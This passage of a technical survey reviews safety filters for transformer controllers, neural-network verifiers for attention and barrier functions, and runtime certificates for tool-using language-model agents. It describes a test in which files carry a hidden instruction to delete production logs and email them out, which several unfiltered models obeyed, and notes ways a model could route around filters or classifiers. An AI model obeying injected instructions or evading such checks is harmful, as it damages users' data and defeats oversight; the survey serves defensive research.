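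The theory doesn't guarantee a bounded memory. Pandey and Singh prove that the norm of S is at most the sum of all the prediction errors so far. They argue that the errors shrink as the memory learns, so the norm levels off. But the errors may not shrink if the inputs keep changing. Suppose S is a row of two numbers, each value is 1, and the layer writes in the direction of the key. If each new key is perpendicular to S, the prediction is always zero and the error is always 1. The norm then grows without limit as √t, reaching about 32 after 1,000 tokens.

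A second proposition states that the matrix I − α̂k̂ᵀ, which describes how the old memory affects the new one, always has norm 1. This is true only if the directions α̂ and k̂ coincide. If they are perpendicular, the norm is 1.618. The rule for choosing α̂ keeps them less than 90 degrees apart, so the norm can exceed 1 but stays below 1.618. The measured norms were 1.000, which is consistent with α̂ and k̂ nearly coinciding in those tests.

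Controlling the memory's norm doesn't make the weights safe for averaging either, because correcting an error can give an older value a negative weight. Suppose the layer stores two values with keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), in that order, writing in the direction of each key. A query close to (0, 1) gives the first value a weight of about −0.48 and the second about 0.8, before any normalisation. This design is a better memory for a transformer whose actions a filter will check, but it can't replace the filter.

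### LyAT and stability with softmax attention

Akbari, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, give a closed-loop proof for a controller that uses ordinary softmax attention. The proof is about stability, meaning that the plant stays close to a desired trajectory. The plant obeys

dx = (f(x) + g₁(x)u)dt + noise,

where f and the effect of the noise are unknown, but g₁, which describes how the control acts, is known. The controller works as follows.

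1. The transformer reads the last 20 states, desired states and tracking errors, along with its own last 20 outputs.
2. It estimates the unknown forces that push the plant off its trajectory.
3. The control law cancels this estimate and adds a correction proportional to the current tracking error.
4. The tracking error also drives a continuous update of all the transformer's weights. A projection keeps the weights within a chosen range.

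The transformer needs no training before the flight. The proof uses a Lyapunov function that adds the squared tracking error and a squared measure of the error in the weights. On average, this function decreases whenever the combined error is large. By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − ϑ, the combined error stays within a fixed radius after a given time. The risk ϑ depends on the initial error, the noise and how well the transformer can represent the unknown forces. The theorem requires control gains that are large enough for the initial error.

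The theorem doesn't involve a safe set or establish forward invariance. An engineer could try to derive safety from it by keeping the desired trajectory well inside the safe set. If the trajectory stays 1 m inside and the error radius is 0.5 m, the plant remains safe with probability at least 1 − ϑ. But the radius and the risk depend on bounds that Akbari and colleagues treat as unknown, including the transformer's approximation error. Until someone establishes those bounds, the theorem gives no numerical margin. Adding a barrier filter is also difficult, because a standard filter needs f.

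The proof expands the network's output as a Taylor series in the weights, but the network contains ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero. This step needs checking before anyone reuses the proof. Smooth activation functions would avoid the problem.

In the experiment, a quadrotor flew a figure of eight outdoors for 240 seconds with a root-mean-square tracking error of 0.2175 m. The error peaked at about 1.5 m at the start and settled to between 0.1 and 0.3 m after roughly ten seconds. In a corridor that allowed only 1 m of deviation, the initial peak would have broken that limit, even though the flight is consistent with the stability theorem. Akbari and colleagues report no comparison with another controller, so we can't tell from this flight how much the transformer contributed.

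LyAT shows that a proof about a closed loop doesn't require linear attention. Its proof relies on bounds on how the network responds to changes in its weights, and on an update rule derived from the Lyapunov function.

### Performance in control

The best evidence for linear attention in control comes from Liang and Lai, who studied *in-context* control. The transformer's weights stay fixed, and it adapts to a new system by reading a record of recent states, actions and rewards. They trained single attention layers to imitate SARSA, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that corrects its estimates of future reward after each step. The systems were small random decision problems with nine states and four actions. The table gives the average reward, with later rewards discounted, on 100 new problems after training on 5,000.

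| Controller | One head | Two heads |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 0.404 | not tested |
| ReLU attention | 0.219 | 0.402 |
| Softmax attention | 0.110 | 0.136 |
| SARSA itself | 0.403 | – |

Linear attention matched its teacher, while softmax attention earned at most about a third of the reward. More training didn't help single-head softmax attention, which had scored 0.125 after 500 problems.

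However, the task favours linear attention. SARSA adds up feature vectors, each multiplied by a prediction error. A linear attention layer can reproduce this exactly by using the features as values and the prediction errors as weights. These weights must be negative when an outcome is worse than expected, but softmax weights can't be. Non-negative weights make softmax suitable for averaging safe actions, but they are a handicap here. Two ReLU heads can represent positive and negative weights separately, and they matched the teacher, which supports this explanation.

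Softmax can also produce such updates if its inputs are prepared differently. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-head softmax construction that matched a linear-attention version to within 10⁻¹² on 60 random batches. It relies on an encoder that writes the logarithms of the required weights into the input, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would find this solution. Xie and colleagues constructed a softmax transformer that performs a different update, averaging prediction errors with softmax weights. In their tests, its estimates of future reward improved as the context grew. They call the linear simplification in earlier theory "unrealistic", but their result covers only evaluating a fixed policy, not choosing actions.

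A later comparison favoured softmax. *PolicyAttention* (Sui, Tang and Chen, 2026) uses policy mirror descent, an algorithm that multiplies each action's old probability π by exp(ηQ) and then normalises, where Q is the action's estimated future reward and η is a step size. This is exactly a softmax of log π + ηQ. On problems with 8 and 16 states, the resulting controller's loss was 18 to 28 times lower than the losses of the paper's own adaptations of Liang and Lai's method and Algorithm Distillation.

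That comparison was also uneven, because the softmax controller used an exact model of each problem while the other methods learned from samples. When a learned estimate replaced the exact calculation, the loss on the 8-state problems was still 20 to 24 times lower, but the controller used 7.2 times as many samples. Together, the two studies suggest that an attention mechanism does well when its formula matches the algorithm it has to carry out. They don't establish that either mechanism is better for control in general.

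Neither result measures safety. Liang and Lai also tested their trained linear transformer on a small grid with a cliff in the middle. After 100 updates, it reached the goal in 4.56 steps on average, the same as SARSA and close to the optimum of 4.50. But the cliff was only a penalty in the reward, and the policy took random actions 10% of the time while learning. A robot in the same situation would need a shield to stop it from entering the cliff.

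Some evidence also suggests that softmax transformers can handle continuous, unstable plants. *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?* (2026) describes a GPT-2-style transformer that learned from an expert controller to stabilise a pole on a cart and a two-link pendulum. It wasn't given each system's physical parameters and had to infer them from a record of how the system moved without control. It generally performed better with a longer record, and it could stabilise some systems outside its training range. For language and other sequence tasks, *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) cites recent linear-attention models that perform about as well as softmax ones. A designer who already has a verified output filter can therefore choose the attention mechanism by testing the options on the task.

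## Bounding a transformer with a neural network verifier

An engineer can also leave the attention mechanism unchanged and compute provable bounds on the trained network's output. Suppose a transformer sets the wall robot's speed directly, with no filter after it. The barrier condition holds if the network's command is at most 0.5(x − 1) at every distance x. A neural network verifier may be able to prove this, just as it can bound a perception network's error.

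Computing the exact range takes too long for all but small networks, so most verifiers compute a *sound* bound instead. A sound bound contains every output the network can produce, but may include some the network can't. If the bound is loose, the verifier may fail to prove a true safety property, but it never proves a false one.

### Linear bound propagation

The simplest sound method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a range. Take a tiny network that commands u = 0.6·ReLU(x − 2), where ReLU(y) is y for positive y and zero otherwise. Its command is safe for every x from 1 to 5 if

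F(x) = 0.5(x − 1) − 0.6·ReLU(x − 2)

never becomes negative. Over this range, the speed limit lies between 0 and 2 m/s and the command between 0 and 1.8 m/s, so interval arithmetic shows only that F is at least −1.8. It combines the lowest limit, at x = 1, with the highest command, at x = 5, although the robot can't be in both places.

*Linear bound propagation* avoids this by bounding each part of the calculation with a linear function of its input. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verifier does this. The steps for the tiny network are as follows.

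1. Find the range of the ReLU's input. For y = x − 2, it is −1 to 3.
2. Enclose the ReLU between two straight lines on that range. The upper line is 0.75(y + 1), and the lower one can be any line through the origin with a slope between zero and one.
3. Work backwards from F. The ReLU has a minus sign in F, so a lower bound on F needs the upper line: F ≥ 0.5(x − 1) − 0.45(y + 1).
4. Substitute y = x − 2, which gives F ≥ 0.05(x − 1).
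5. Take the minimum over the range, which is zero at x = 1.

The network therefore satisfies the barrier condition at every distance from 1 to 5 m. A deeper network needs steps 3 and 4 for each layer, and one such pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

If the result is inconclusive, α,β-CROWN splits the input range into smaller boxes and bounds each one separately, because straight lines fit a curve better over a short range. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a GPU. It also uses gradient descent to search for counterexamples, which are inputs that violate the property. A run can end with a proof, a counterexample, or neither if time runs out.

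The verifier can analyze the network, the plant's model and the barrier function as one function. It accepts only box-shaped sets of inputs, and most safe sets aren't boxes. Li and colleagues therefore draw a box around the safe set and check that every state in the box either has h(x) < 0 or satisfies the barrier condition.

### Why attention makes bounds loose

An attention head multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input. Suppose an input t, such as the brightness of a camera image, can vary between −0.5 and 0.5. The head has one query, q = 1 + t, and two tokens. The first token has the key k = 1 − t and the value 2 m/s. The second token's key and value are both zero. The output is 2 m/s times the first token's softmax weight. The robot is at x = 4, where the speed limit is 1.5 m/s.

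The first token's score is qk = 1 − t², which lies between 0.75 and 1. The true output is between 1.36 and 1.46 m/s, so the head is safe. Interval arithmetic can't prove this:

1. Both q and k lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so their product lies between 0.25 and 2.25.
2. The second token's score is zero, so the first token's weight is 1/(1 + e^(−qk)), which lies between 0.56 and 0.90.
3. The output lies between 1.12 and 1.81 m/s.

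The upper bound is above the limit because step 1 treats q and k as if they could both be large at once.

The softmax can loosen the bound further. If a verifier bounds the numerator and denominator of the first weight separately, the upper bound on that weight is 9.49/2.28 = 4.15, although no weight can exceed one. The formula in step 2 avoids this error, but bounding the two weights separately still does not account for their sum being one. If both tokens had the value 2 m/s, the output would always be 2 m/s, but upper bounds of 0.90 and 0.44 on the weights would allow 2.68 m/s.

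Linear bounds keep track of how q and k depend on t. For these ranges, two planes lie above the product:

qk ≤ 1.5q + 0.5k − 0.75 and qk ≤ 0.5q + 1.5k − 0.75.

In terms of t, the right-hand sides are 1.25 + t and 1.25 − t. Either plane alone allows a score of up to 1.75 and a speed of up to 1.70 m/s. Averaging the two planes gives 1.25 for every t, which lowers the speed bound to 1.55 m/s. If the verifier splits the range at t = 0 and computes new planes for each half, one plane in each half limits the score to exactly 1. The speed bound falls to 1.46 m/s, and the proof succeeds with two pieces, whereas interval arithmetic would need ten.

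The largest gap between a product and one of these planes is the width of q's range times the width of k's. Halving both widths cuts the gap to a quarter. But a real head adds up many products for each score (64 in GPT-2 small), and their gaps add up too. Splitting also becomes impractical when there are many inputs. Halving the range of each of ten inputs gives 1,024 boxes, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. With that many inputs, a verifier can split the ranges of values inside the network instead.

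*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the difficulty of bounding attention comes from the product of queries and keys, not from the softmax. If the query is fixed and the tokens vary within boxes or ellipsoids, an algorithm can find the exact worst case for one head in polynomial time. If the query varies too, the problem over boxes is NP-hard even with two tokens, so no known method is both exact and fast on every instance. Linear attention also multiplies queries by keys, so removing the softmax doesn't remove this source of loose bounds.

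### Tighter bounds for attention

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced linear bounds for attention that use one of the two planes for every product. Two methods from 2026 use a mixture of the planes instead. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, give each product its own mixing parameter and adjust all the parameters by gradient descent to improve the bound on the network's final output. They also tried planes that touch a curved bound on the product, but the mixtures usually worked better.

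Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, arrive at the same mixtures by a different route. If U₁ and U₂ are the two upper planes, the tighter one at each point is

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

Replacing the ReLU with a line of slope a below it gives (1 − a)U₁ + aU₂. In the example above, a = 0.5 gives the average of U₁ and U₂. A fast version of the BuFFeT verifier uses a simple rule to set a to 0 or 1 for each product, and a slower version optimises every slope.

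Both papers tested transformers that classify the sentiment of a sentence. The verifier lets the vector for one word move anywhere within a given radius and tries to prove that the classification can't change. A larger proved radius means a tighter bound.

Ataei's method replaces each product of uncertain quantities with an entry in a matrix that must be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of actual products is. This constraint links the products, so the bound accounts for both where a head attends and what it reads there. Methods that bound one operation at a time instead add up each operation's worst error, even if no single input causes them all. If the input range shrinks tenfold, the error of Ataei's bound shrinks about a hundredfold, while the error of an interval bound shrinks only about tenfold.

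| Work | What it verified | Improvement over earlier linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Transformers with 1–3 layers and width 256 | Average radius 0.3–10% larger |
| Liu and colleagues | Transformers with 1–6 layers and width 512, and TinyBERT (4 layers) | Radius up to 3.6 times as large |
| Ataei | Single attention heads of GPT-2 small, width 768 | Bound typically 4–20 times tighter |

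The figures aren't directly comparable. The 3.6 for Liu and colleagues is the best case among tasks on six-layer networks, and their method made little difference on one-layer networks. Huang and colleagues found a larger radius than the older method did in more than 85% of cases, but most of the gains were small. They claim in their introduction that the method verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods can't, a much stronger claim that these results don't support. Ataei's results cover each head separately, not the whole of GPT-2, whose 12 layers would each add to the error.

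Tighter bounds take longer to compute. On a three-layer network, Huang and colleagues' method took up to 100 seconds to check one radius, compared with 21 seconds for the older method. Finding the largest radius took about 15 checks. On a six-layer network, Liu and colleagues' slower version took 974 seconds on average to find the largest radius. The older method took 11 seconds, and their fast version took 13 seconds and proved radii up to 1.8 times as large. These times are acceptable for a check before deployment but not inside a control loop.

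Another option is to change the transformer so that a solver can verify it exactly. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work on transformers that use sparsemax, a piecewise-linear alternative to softmax. Verification then becomes a mixed-integer optimisation problem, which a solver can decide without false alarms. But this scales less well than linear bounds. Huang and colleagues judge that exact methods can't yet handle transformers the size of BERT, a 2018 language model whose smaller version has about 110 million parameters.

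### Closing the loop

The barrier condition needs only one check over all states, and the proof then covers all later time. If no suitable barrier function h is available, an engineer can instead compute which states the robot could reach, one step at a time. At each step, the verifier bounds the network's action over the current set of states, and the engineer uses this bound and the plant's model to bound the next set. This proof covers only the steps computed, and any looseness in one step's bounds enlarges the next set.

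Suppose the wall robot starts between 4 and 5 m, holds each command for one second, and uses a network that commands exactly 0.5(x − 1). The table shows the robot's true range of positions and the range from interval arithmetic.

| Time | True range | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 to 5 m | 4 to 5 m |
| 1 second | 2.5 to 3 m | 2 to 3.5 m |
| 2 seconds | 1.75 to 2 m | 0.75 to 3 m |

After two seconds, the bound includes positions beyond the one-metre line, although the robot is still at least 0.75 m from it. The true range shrinks because a robot farther from the wall drives faster, but interval arithmetic treats distance and speed as independent. A method that keeps the next position as the linear function 0.5x + 0.5 gets the exact range.

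*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, a tool that preserves the dependence on the starting state from step to step by representing each set of states as a linear function of that state plus an interval for the remaining error. For a neural controller, linear bound propagation gives the action in the same form. DiffReach then uses a polynomial approximation and a checked error interval to bound the plant's motion until the next control update.

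The bounds still become loose over long periods. In a quadrotor test with a neural controller, Shen and Chou extended the runs to five times their original length. The median bound then had 18.6 times the volume of the region that random samples reached. Splitting the starting set reduced that ratio to 6.2. These figures exclude the runs in which the bound became infinite (42% without splitting and 24% with it).

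How loose the bounds are depends on the plant as well as on the number of state variables. For a simulated swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables, the bounds on position were on average 37% wider than the sampled range after 100 steps. For an arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, the bound on the tip's horizontal position was 75% wider than the sampled range, and splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced this only to 53%. Samples can miss some reachable states, so the true excess may be smaller.

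Training can make a network easier to verify. Shen and Chou add a penalty for large reachable sets to the training loss, which gave much tighter bounds with only slightly worse tracking. Li and colleagues report that a quadrotor model trained directly on the verifier's bounds took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples. In DiffReach, the plant's model may be a neural network, and the difference between that model and the real robot needs a separate bound.

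The same tools could in principle verify a transformer controller, since α,β-CROWN supports softmax and matrix multiplication. None of the examples in Li and colleagues' tutorial includes a transformer controller, and Liu and colleagues leave such controllers to future work, but someone may still have verified one. Akbari and colleagues' stability theorem for LyAT covers a closed loop with a transformer, but they derived it analytically and didn't compute bounds for a trained network.

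A transformer controller that reads past observations would add a new source of looseness. The observations in its window all come from one trajectory, but a box that lets each one vary separately includes many histories the robot could never produce. The verifier would have to prove the network safe for those too.

### The gap to deployed VLAs

The largest complete transformers in these studies are far smaller than a VLA. The six-layer network that Liu and colleagues verified has about 9 million weights, excluding its word vectors. OpenVLA, the model behind the OpenVLA-OFT policy in the AEGIS tests, has a 32-layer language model and about 7 billion parameters in total, more than 700 times as many.

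Computation time grows quickly with depth. Liu and colleagues' slower version took almost ten times as long with six layers as with three. If this trend continued, a 32-layer network of the same width would take between two and three days per task. OpenVLA's language model has 32 layers and is eight times as wide.

The proved radius also shrinks as networks get deeper. In one set of tests by Huang and colleagues, the average radius fell from 0.32 with one layer to 0.14 with three. Deeper networks may be more fragile, or their bounds may just be looser. Ataei points out that we can't tell which from a weak certificate alone.

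The verified properties are much simpler than those a robot needs. Both studies of complete transformers mainly changed one word's vector, whereas a change in lighting affects every part of a camera image. Huang and colleagues didn't test more than three changed positions because the radii would have been very small. Liu and colleagues' one- to six-layer models also avoid a difficult operation by not dividing by the spread of the values during normalisation. For a VLA such as π0.5, the verifier would also have to carry its bounds through every flow-matching step.

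These methods have therefore not come close to bounding a full VLA tightly enough for a safety proof. A more realistic target is a small transformer that reads a few sensor values, especially if it is trained with the verifier's bounds.

### Barrier functions that are neural networks

A verifier can be more useful for checking the barrier function than for checking the transformer. If a quadratic program enforces a valid barrier function, the transformer only proposes actions, and its size doesn't affect the safety proof. The barrier function can be a much smaller network, and its input is the plant's state, which may have only a few variables. Tan and colleagues tested learned barrier functions only at sampled states, but a verifier can check every state in a region.

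Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, check two conditions on a network B(x):

1. B(x) is negative at every unsafe state.
2. Wherever B(x) is non-negative, some available action satisfies Ḃ ≥ −α(B).

Suppose training produces B(x) = tanh(x − 1.2) for the version of the wall robot whose motors can't run slower than 0.2 m/s. The first condition holds because B is negative for every x below 1.2. The second fails just above 1.2. At x = 1.3 with α(B) = 0.5B, B may fall by at most 0.05 per second, but the slowest available command makes it fall by 0.2 per second. The verifier would return this state as a counterexample. More training can't fix this, because a robot that can't stop will eventually reach the line from any distance.

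A network that is negative everywhere would pass both checks, even for this robot, because the safe set it defines is empty. So the engineer must also verify that B is non-negative at every state where the robot may start.

The second condition is harder to verify because it contains the gradient of B. By the chain rule, this gradient is a product of one matrix per layer, and each matrix depends on the state through the slopes of the activation functions. The verifier again has to bound products of uncertain quantities. Vertovec and colleagues do this with the same kind of planes that the attention verifiers use, then multiply the result by bounds on the plant's model and split any region where the bound is inconclusive.

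The search for a safe action is easier because Ḃ is linear in the action. If the available actions form a box or another convex polytope, Ḃ reaches its largest value at a corner, so Li and colleagues check only the corners. There can still be many of them, since the box for ten independent motors has 1,024.

Earlier work mostly used SMT solvers, which check the exact nonlinear formula and become slow as the network grows. Vertovec and colleagues report that linear bounds let them verify larger barrier networks than those solvers could. The number of state variables still limits their method, as it does grid-based methods. Their method also accepts activation functions with a corner, such as ReLU, but the invariance theorem requires a continuously differentiable B, so the barrier network needs either a smooth activation such as tanh or a version of the theorem that allows corners.

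## Filtering language-model agents that act through text and software

A barrier function needs equations for the plant, but many language-model agents act on systems that have no such equations. They edit files, send emails and make payments through *tool calls*, which are requests to run a particular piece of software. If a filter checks each call before it runs, the proof still doesn't depend on what the model proposes. However, the engineer must know which calls are safe in which situations, and this requires substitutes for the state, action, dynamics and safe set.

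Four recent designs choose these substitutes differently. The design in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) filters tool calls using probabilities estimated from logs. Two others adjust a language model's hidden vectors, the numbers its layers compute for each token. They are BarrierSteer, from *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), and BRT-Align, from *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025). SafeGate, from *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), checks commands and plans for a robot.

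| Part of the proof | Tool-call certificate | BarrierSteer | BRT-Align | SafeGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | True-or-false facts about the environment | Hidden vector at one layer | Hidden vector at one layer | Symbolic description of the scene |
| Action | Type of tool call | Change to the vector | Change to the vector | Step in a plan |
| Dynamics | Probabilities learned from logs, with error bounds | Assumed: the vector moves as commanded | The language model, summarised by a learned value function | Symbolic effects of each step |
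| Safe set | Chosen by the engineer | Learned from labelled responses | Set by a learned text classifier | Human-written templates, selected by a language model |

### From logs to an uncertain model

Baheri and Wei describe the agent's situation with a few true-or-false *predicates*, such as whether the agent has write permission and whether an irreversible call has already run. Each combination of values is one state. The actions are types of tool call, plus HALT, which hands control to a person. They use the logs to count how often each next state followed each pair of state and action.

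These frequencies contain sampling error, and the usual formulas for that error assume a sample size fixed in advance. In an agent's logs, the sample size can depend on the outcomes, since an agent may stop using a tool after its first failure. Baheri and Wei therefore choose a number n for each pair before examining the logs, and use exactly the first n outcomes. If the logs contain fewer than n, they assume nothing about the probabilities of the possible next states.

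Otherwise, they allow every probability distribution within a distance r of the observed frequencies:

r = √((2/n) ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)).

Here k is the number of possible next states, and R is the number of pairs whose outcome is uncertain. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true distributions for all pairs lie within their allowed sets.

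The filter is a list of permitted actions for each state. Let Vₘ(s) be the worst-case probability of reaching a harmful state within the next m calls from state s. It is 1 if harm has already occurred and 0 after HALT. For any other state, V₀(s) = 0 and

Vₘ(s) = max Σ q(s′)Vₘ₋₁(s′),

where the maximum covers every permitted action and every allowed distribution q. The worst distribution is easy to find: move up to r/2 of the probability from the least harmful next states to the most harmful ones.

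### A three-state example

Suppose an agent maintains a customer database in a task of at most five calls. The state is "working", "harmed" or "stopped", and it never changes once it is "harmed" or "stopped". The agent can edit, delete or HALT. The engineer wants the probability of harm to be at most 5%, with δ = 0.05, and commits to using n = 40,000 logged calls for each of edit and delete. The logs contain enough edits, and 40 of the first 40,000 caused harm, but there are fewer than 40,000 deletes.

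1. Edit and delete each have two possible next states, "working" and "harmed", so k = 2 and R = 2. The distance r for edit is √(2 ln 80 / 40,000) = 0.0148.
2. The observed probability of harm from an edit is 0.001. Moving r/2 = 0.0074 from "working" to "harmed" raises it to 0.0084.
3. The logs set no limit on delete, so its worst-case probability of harm is 1. The filter can't permit delete and meet the 5% budget.
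4. With only edit and HALT permitted, V₁ = 0.0084.
5. With two calls left, harm can happen on the first edit or, if it doesn't, on the second: V₂ = 0.0084 + 0.9916 × 0.0084 = 0.0167.
6. Repeating this gives V₃ = 0.0250, V₄ = 0.0332 and V₅ = 0.0413.

The certified risk is therefore 4.1%, which is within the budget. Treating the observed frequency as exact would give 0.5%. Uncertainty accounts for nearly 90% of the bound for each call, and halving it takes four times as many logs. The formula also gives a loose bound for rare events. For an action with only two outcomes, a standard exact interval on the same data would put the probability of harm from one edit below about 0.14%.

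### Why the bound covers every admitted controller

The certificate doesn't depend on how the model chooses among permitted actions, so replacing the language model doesn't require a new one. If the model chooses at random, its risk is an average of the risks of those actions, which can't exceed the largest of them. The same argument applies at every earlier call, whatever the model has read or remembered. Vₘ is therefore an upper bound on the risk of any controller that takes only permitted actions, as long as the true probabilities lie in the allowed sets. In the example, an agent that edits five times has the largest possible risk, and one that edits twice and stops has a risk of at most 1.7%.

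*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that learns a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for moving between states, from an agent's past runs. These probabilities depend on both the agent's choices and the environment's responses. The chain can predict trouble for agents that behave like those in the recorded runs, but its predictions may be wrong for a new model that makes different choices.

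The certificate's 4.1% is the risk of harm in one task, while its 95% confidence applies to the collection of the logs. If the logs fall in the other 5%, the bound may be wrong for every task that relies on them. Even if the bound is right, an agent that performs 100 tasks a day at 4.1% risk each would cause harm about four times a day.

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. Given the predicates and the action, the rest of the history doesn't affect the next state's probabilities.
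2. Once harm has occurred, the state records it permanently.
3. HALT is always available and always safe.
4. The environment responds in the same way whichever model makes the call.
5. The engineer's list of possible next states leaves none out.

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose deleting a file is harmless if a backup exists, but no predicate records backups. If the logs came from an agent that always makes a backup first, the estimated risk would be far too low for an agent that doesn't. Baheri and Wei also prove a version of the bound that allows small violations of this assumption. If history can shift the next-state probabilities by a distance of at most η, the bound on a task of T calls grows by at most Tη/2. With ten calls and η = 0.01, that is five percentage points, which would use up the whole budget in the example.

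### Choosing what to forbid

A filter that permits only HALT always meets the budget, but it stops the agent from doing anything. To find a more useful one, Baheri and Wei start with every action permitted and remove one at a time until the certified risk is low enough. They favour removals that reduce risk the most for the least loss of useful behaviour, which they measure by how often a competent reference agent takes the action. They also try to keep the goal reachable. The engineer can use the same logs to choose and certify the filter, because the confidence statement covers every state–action pair, whichever filter is chosen.

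The filter is not claimed to be the least restrictive possible. With a risk budget, there may be no single best choice of which actions to permit. If two actions each add a 4% risk and the budget is 5%, the filter can permit either action but not both. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves, within its general framework, that no shield for probabilistic safety is both safe and maximally permissive. It also points out that standard probabilistic shields don't guarantee a limit on the overall risk.

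### Tests of the certificate

Baheri and Wei first tested their method in a small grid world where they could calculate the true risk. An agent had to cross a 7 × 7 grid around a dangerous block, and its moves slipped 16% of the time. A filter built from 12,000 logged episodes had a certified risk of 7.2%, while the true worst case was 0.9%. In 100 repetitions with new logs, the true risk never exceeded the certificate or the 10% budget. But the filter was restrictive. It forbade 50.5% of the state–action pairs, compared with 25.5% if the method could have used every logged sample instead of only the first n.

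The second test used a simulated file system. The agent had to obtain confirmation and then make an authorised change to a protected directory. It could cause harm either by giving itself access before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from a competent scripted agent that never did either. A filter that treated the observed frequencies as exact gave these unseen hazards a probability of zero and forbade nothing. An adversarial controller then caused harm every time. A certificate for the scripted agent alone failed in the same way. The robust filter prevented all harm while forbidding 4.2% of the pairs. A simpler rule that blocked any pair with fewer than ten observations was also safe, but it forbade 80.2%.

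The robust filter's certified risk in this test was zero to two decimal places. The logs alone can't have produced so low a bound, because with 4,000 samples per pair, the formula for r would add at least two percentage points for any permitted action that might lead directly to harm. The bound must therefore come mainly from the engineer's lists of possible next states, which rule out harm from the permitted actions. If a list omitted a state that could actually occur, the true risk could be higher than the certified risk.

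Baheri and Wei then applied the same filter to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, without collecting new logs. They ran each model at temperatures of 0 and 1, a setting that controls how random its choices are. In 39 of each controller's 150 episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The filter blocked forbidden calls and prompted the model to try again, but halted the task if it blocked four calls in a row. The table gives the results for five of the seven controllers.

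| Controller | Harm, no filter | Harm, filter | Success, no filter | Success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

None of the seven controllers caused harm in 1,050 filtered episodes. For each controller, this is consistent with a true harm rate of up to 2%. Without the filter, the 7B model at temperature 0 caused harm only when attacked, in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes. The filter prevented all of these harms by blocking the injected delete calls. The 3B model succeeded more often with the filter. It tended to change permissions too early, and after the filter blocked that call, it often went back for the confirmation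 it had skipped.

These are small models from 2024 with six simple tools. The theorem also covers stronger models, but they could be more likely to violate its assumptions. For instance, if a write call can create a script that another program runs later, a model might delete files without issuing a delete call. The certificate would cover this only if the predicates, actions and possible next states included it.

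The logs can reveal some missing predicates. Baheri and Wei tested whether the previous state still affected what happened next, given the current state and action. They found no such effect with the full set of predicates. When they removed the confirmation predicate, the test detected this effect in four of the seven pairs with enough data. But the test can't detect dependence on something that no predicate records and the previous state doesn't reflect, so they conclude that it can refute a set of predicates but never certify one.

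### Predicates that need judgement, and stops that aren't safe

Some rules can be checked exactly, such as whether a user has permission to write to a file, but others depend on judgement. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers an assistant that sends emails and money. A filter can enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient just by adding up the amounts, but to stop the assistant from emailing personal information to strangers, the filter must decide whether a text contains personal information.

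When the predicates are exact, Ray proves that a filter can enforce a rule without blocking compliant behaviour only if every violation becomes final at some identifiable call, which the filter can then refuse. The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" doesn't meet this condition because it is a liveness requirement, not a safety requirement. When the payment goes through, the rule hasn't been violated yet, and blocking the payment would also stop payments that the assistant would have confirmed.

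When a learned classifier supplies the predicate, the engineer has to trade missed violations against wrongly blocked calls. Ray shows that no filter using the same information can improve on the best trade-off between them. If the classifier misses 2% of violations, on average one of every 50 forbidden emails gets through, and an attacker who rephrases the text may get many more through. A wrong predicate gives the tool-call certificate a wrong state, just as a wrong distance did for the wall robot.

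Ray also warns that blocking a call changes what the agent proposes next, so logs recorded without a filter may not predict how often a filtered agent causes harm. Baheri and Wei avoid this problem by bounding the risk for every sequence of permitted actions, including any the agent might try after a call is blocked.

In other applications, stopping can be unsafe. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, point out that an agent steering a car towards an obstacle can cause a crash by refusing to act. They used the outcomes of simulated runs to train a small language model to detect danger and choose a recovery action. When the model controlled a simulated car from text descriptions, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with access to the exact state still failed in 13.2%.

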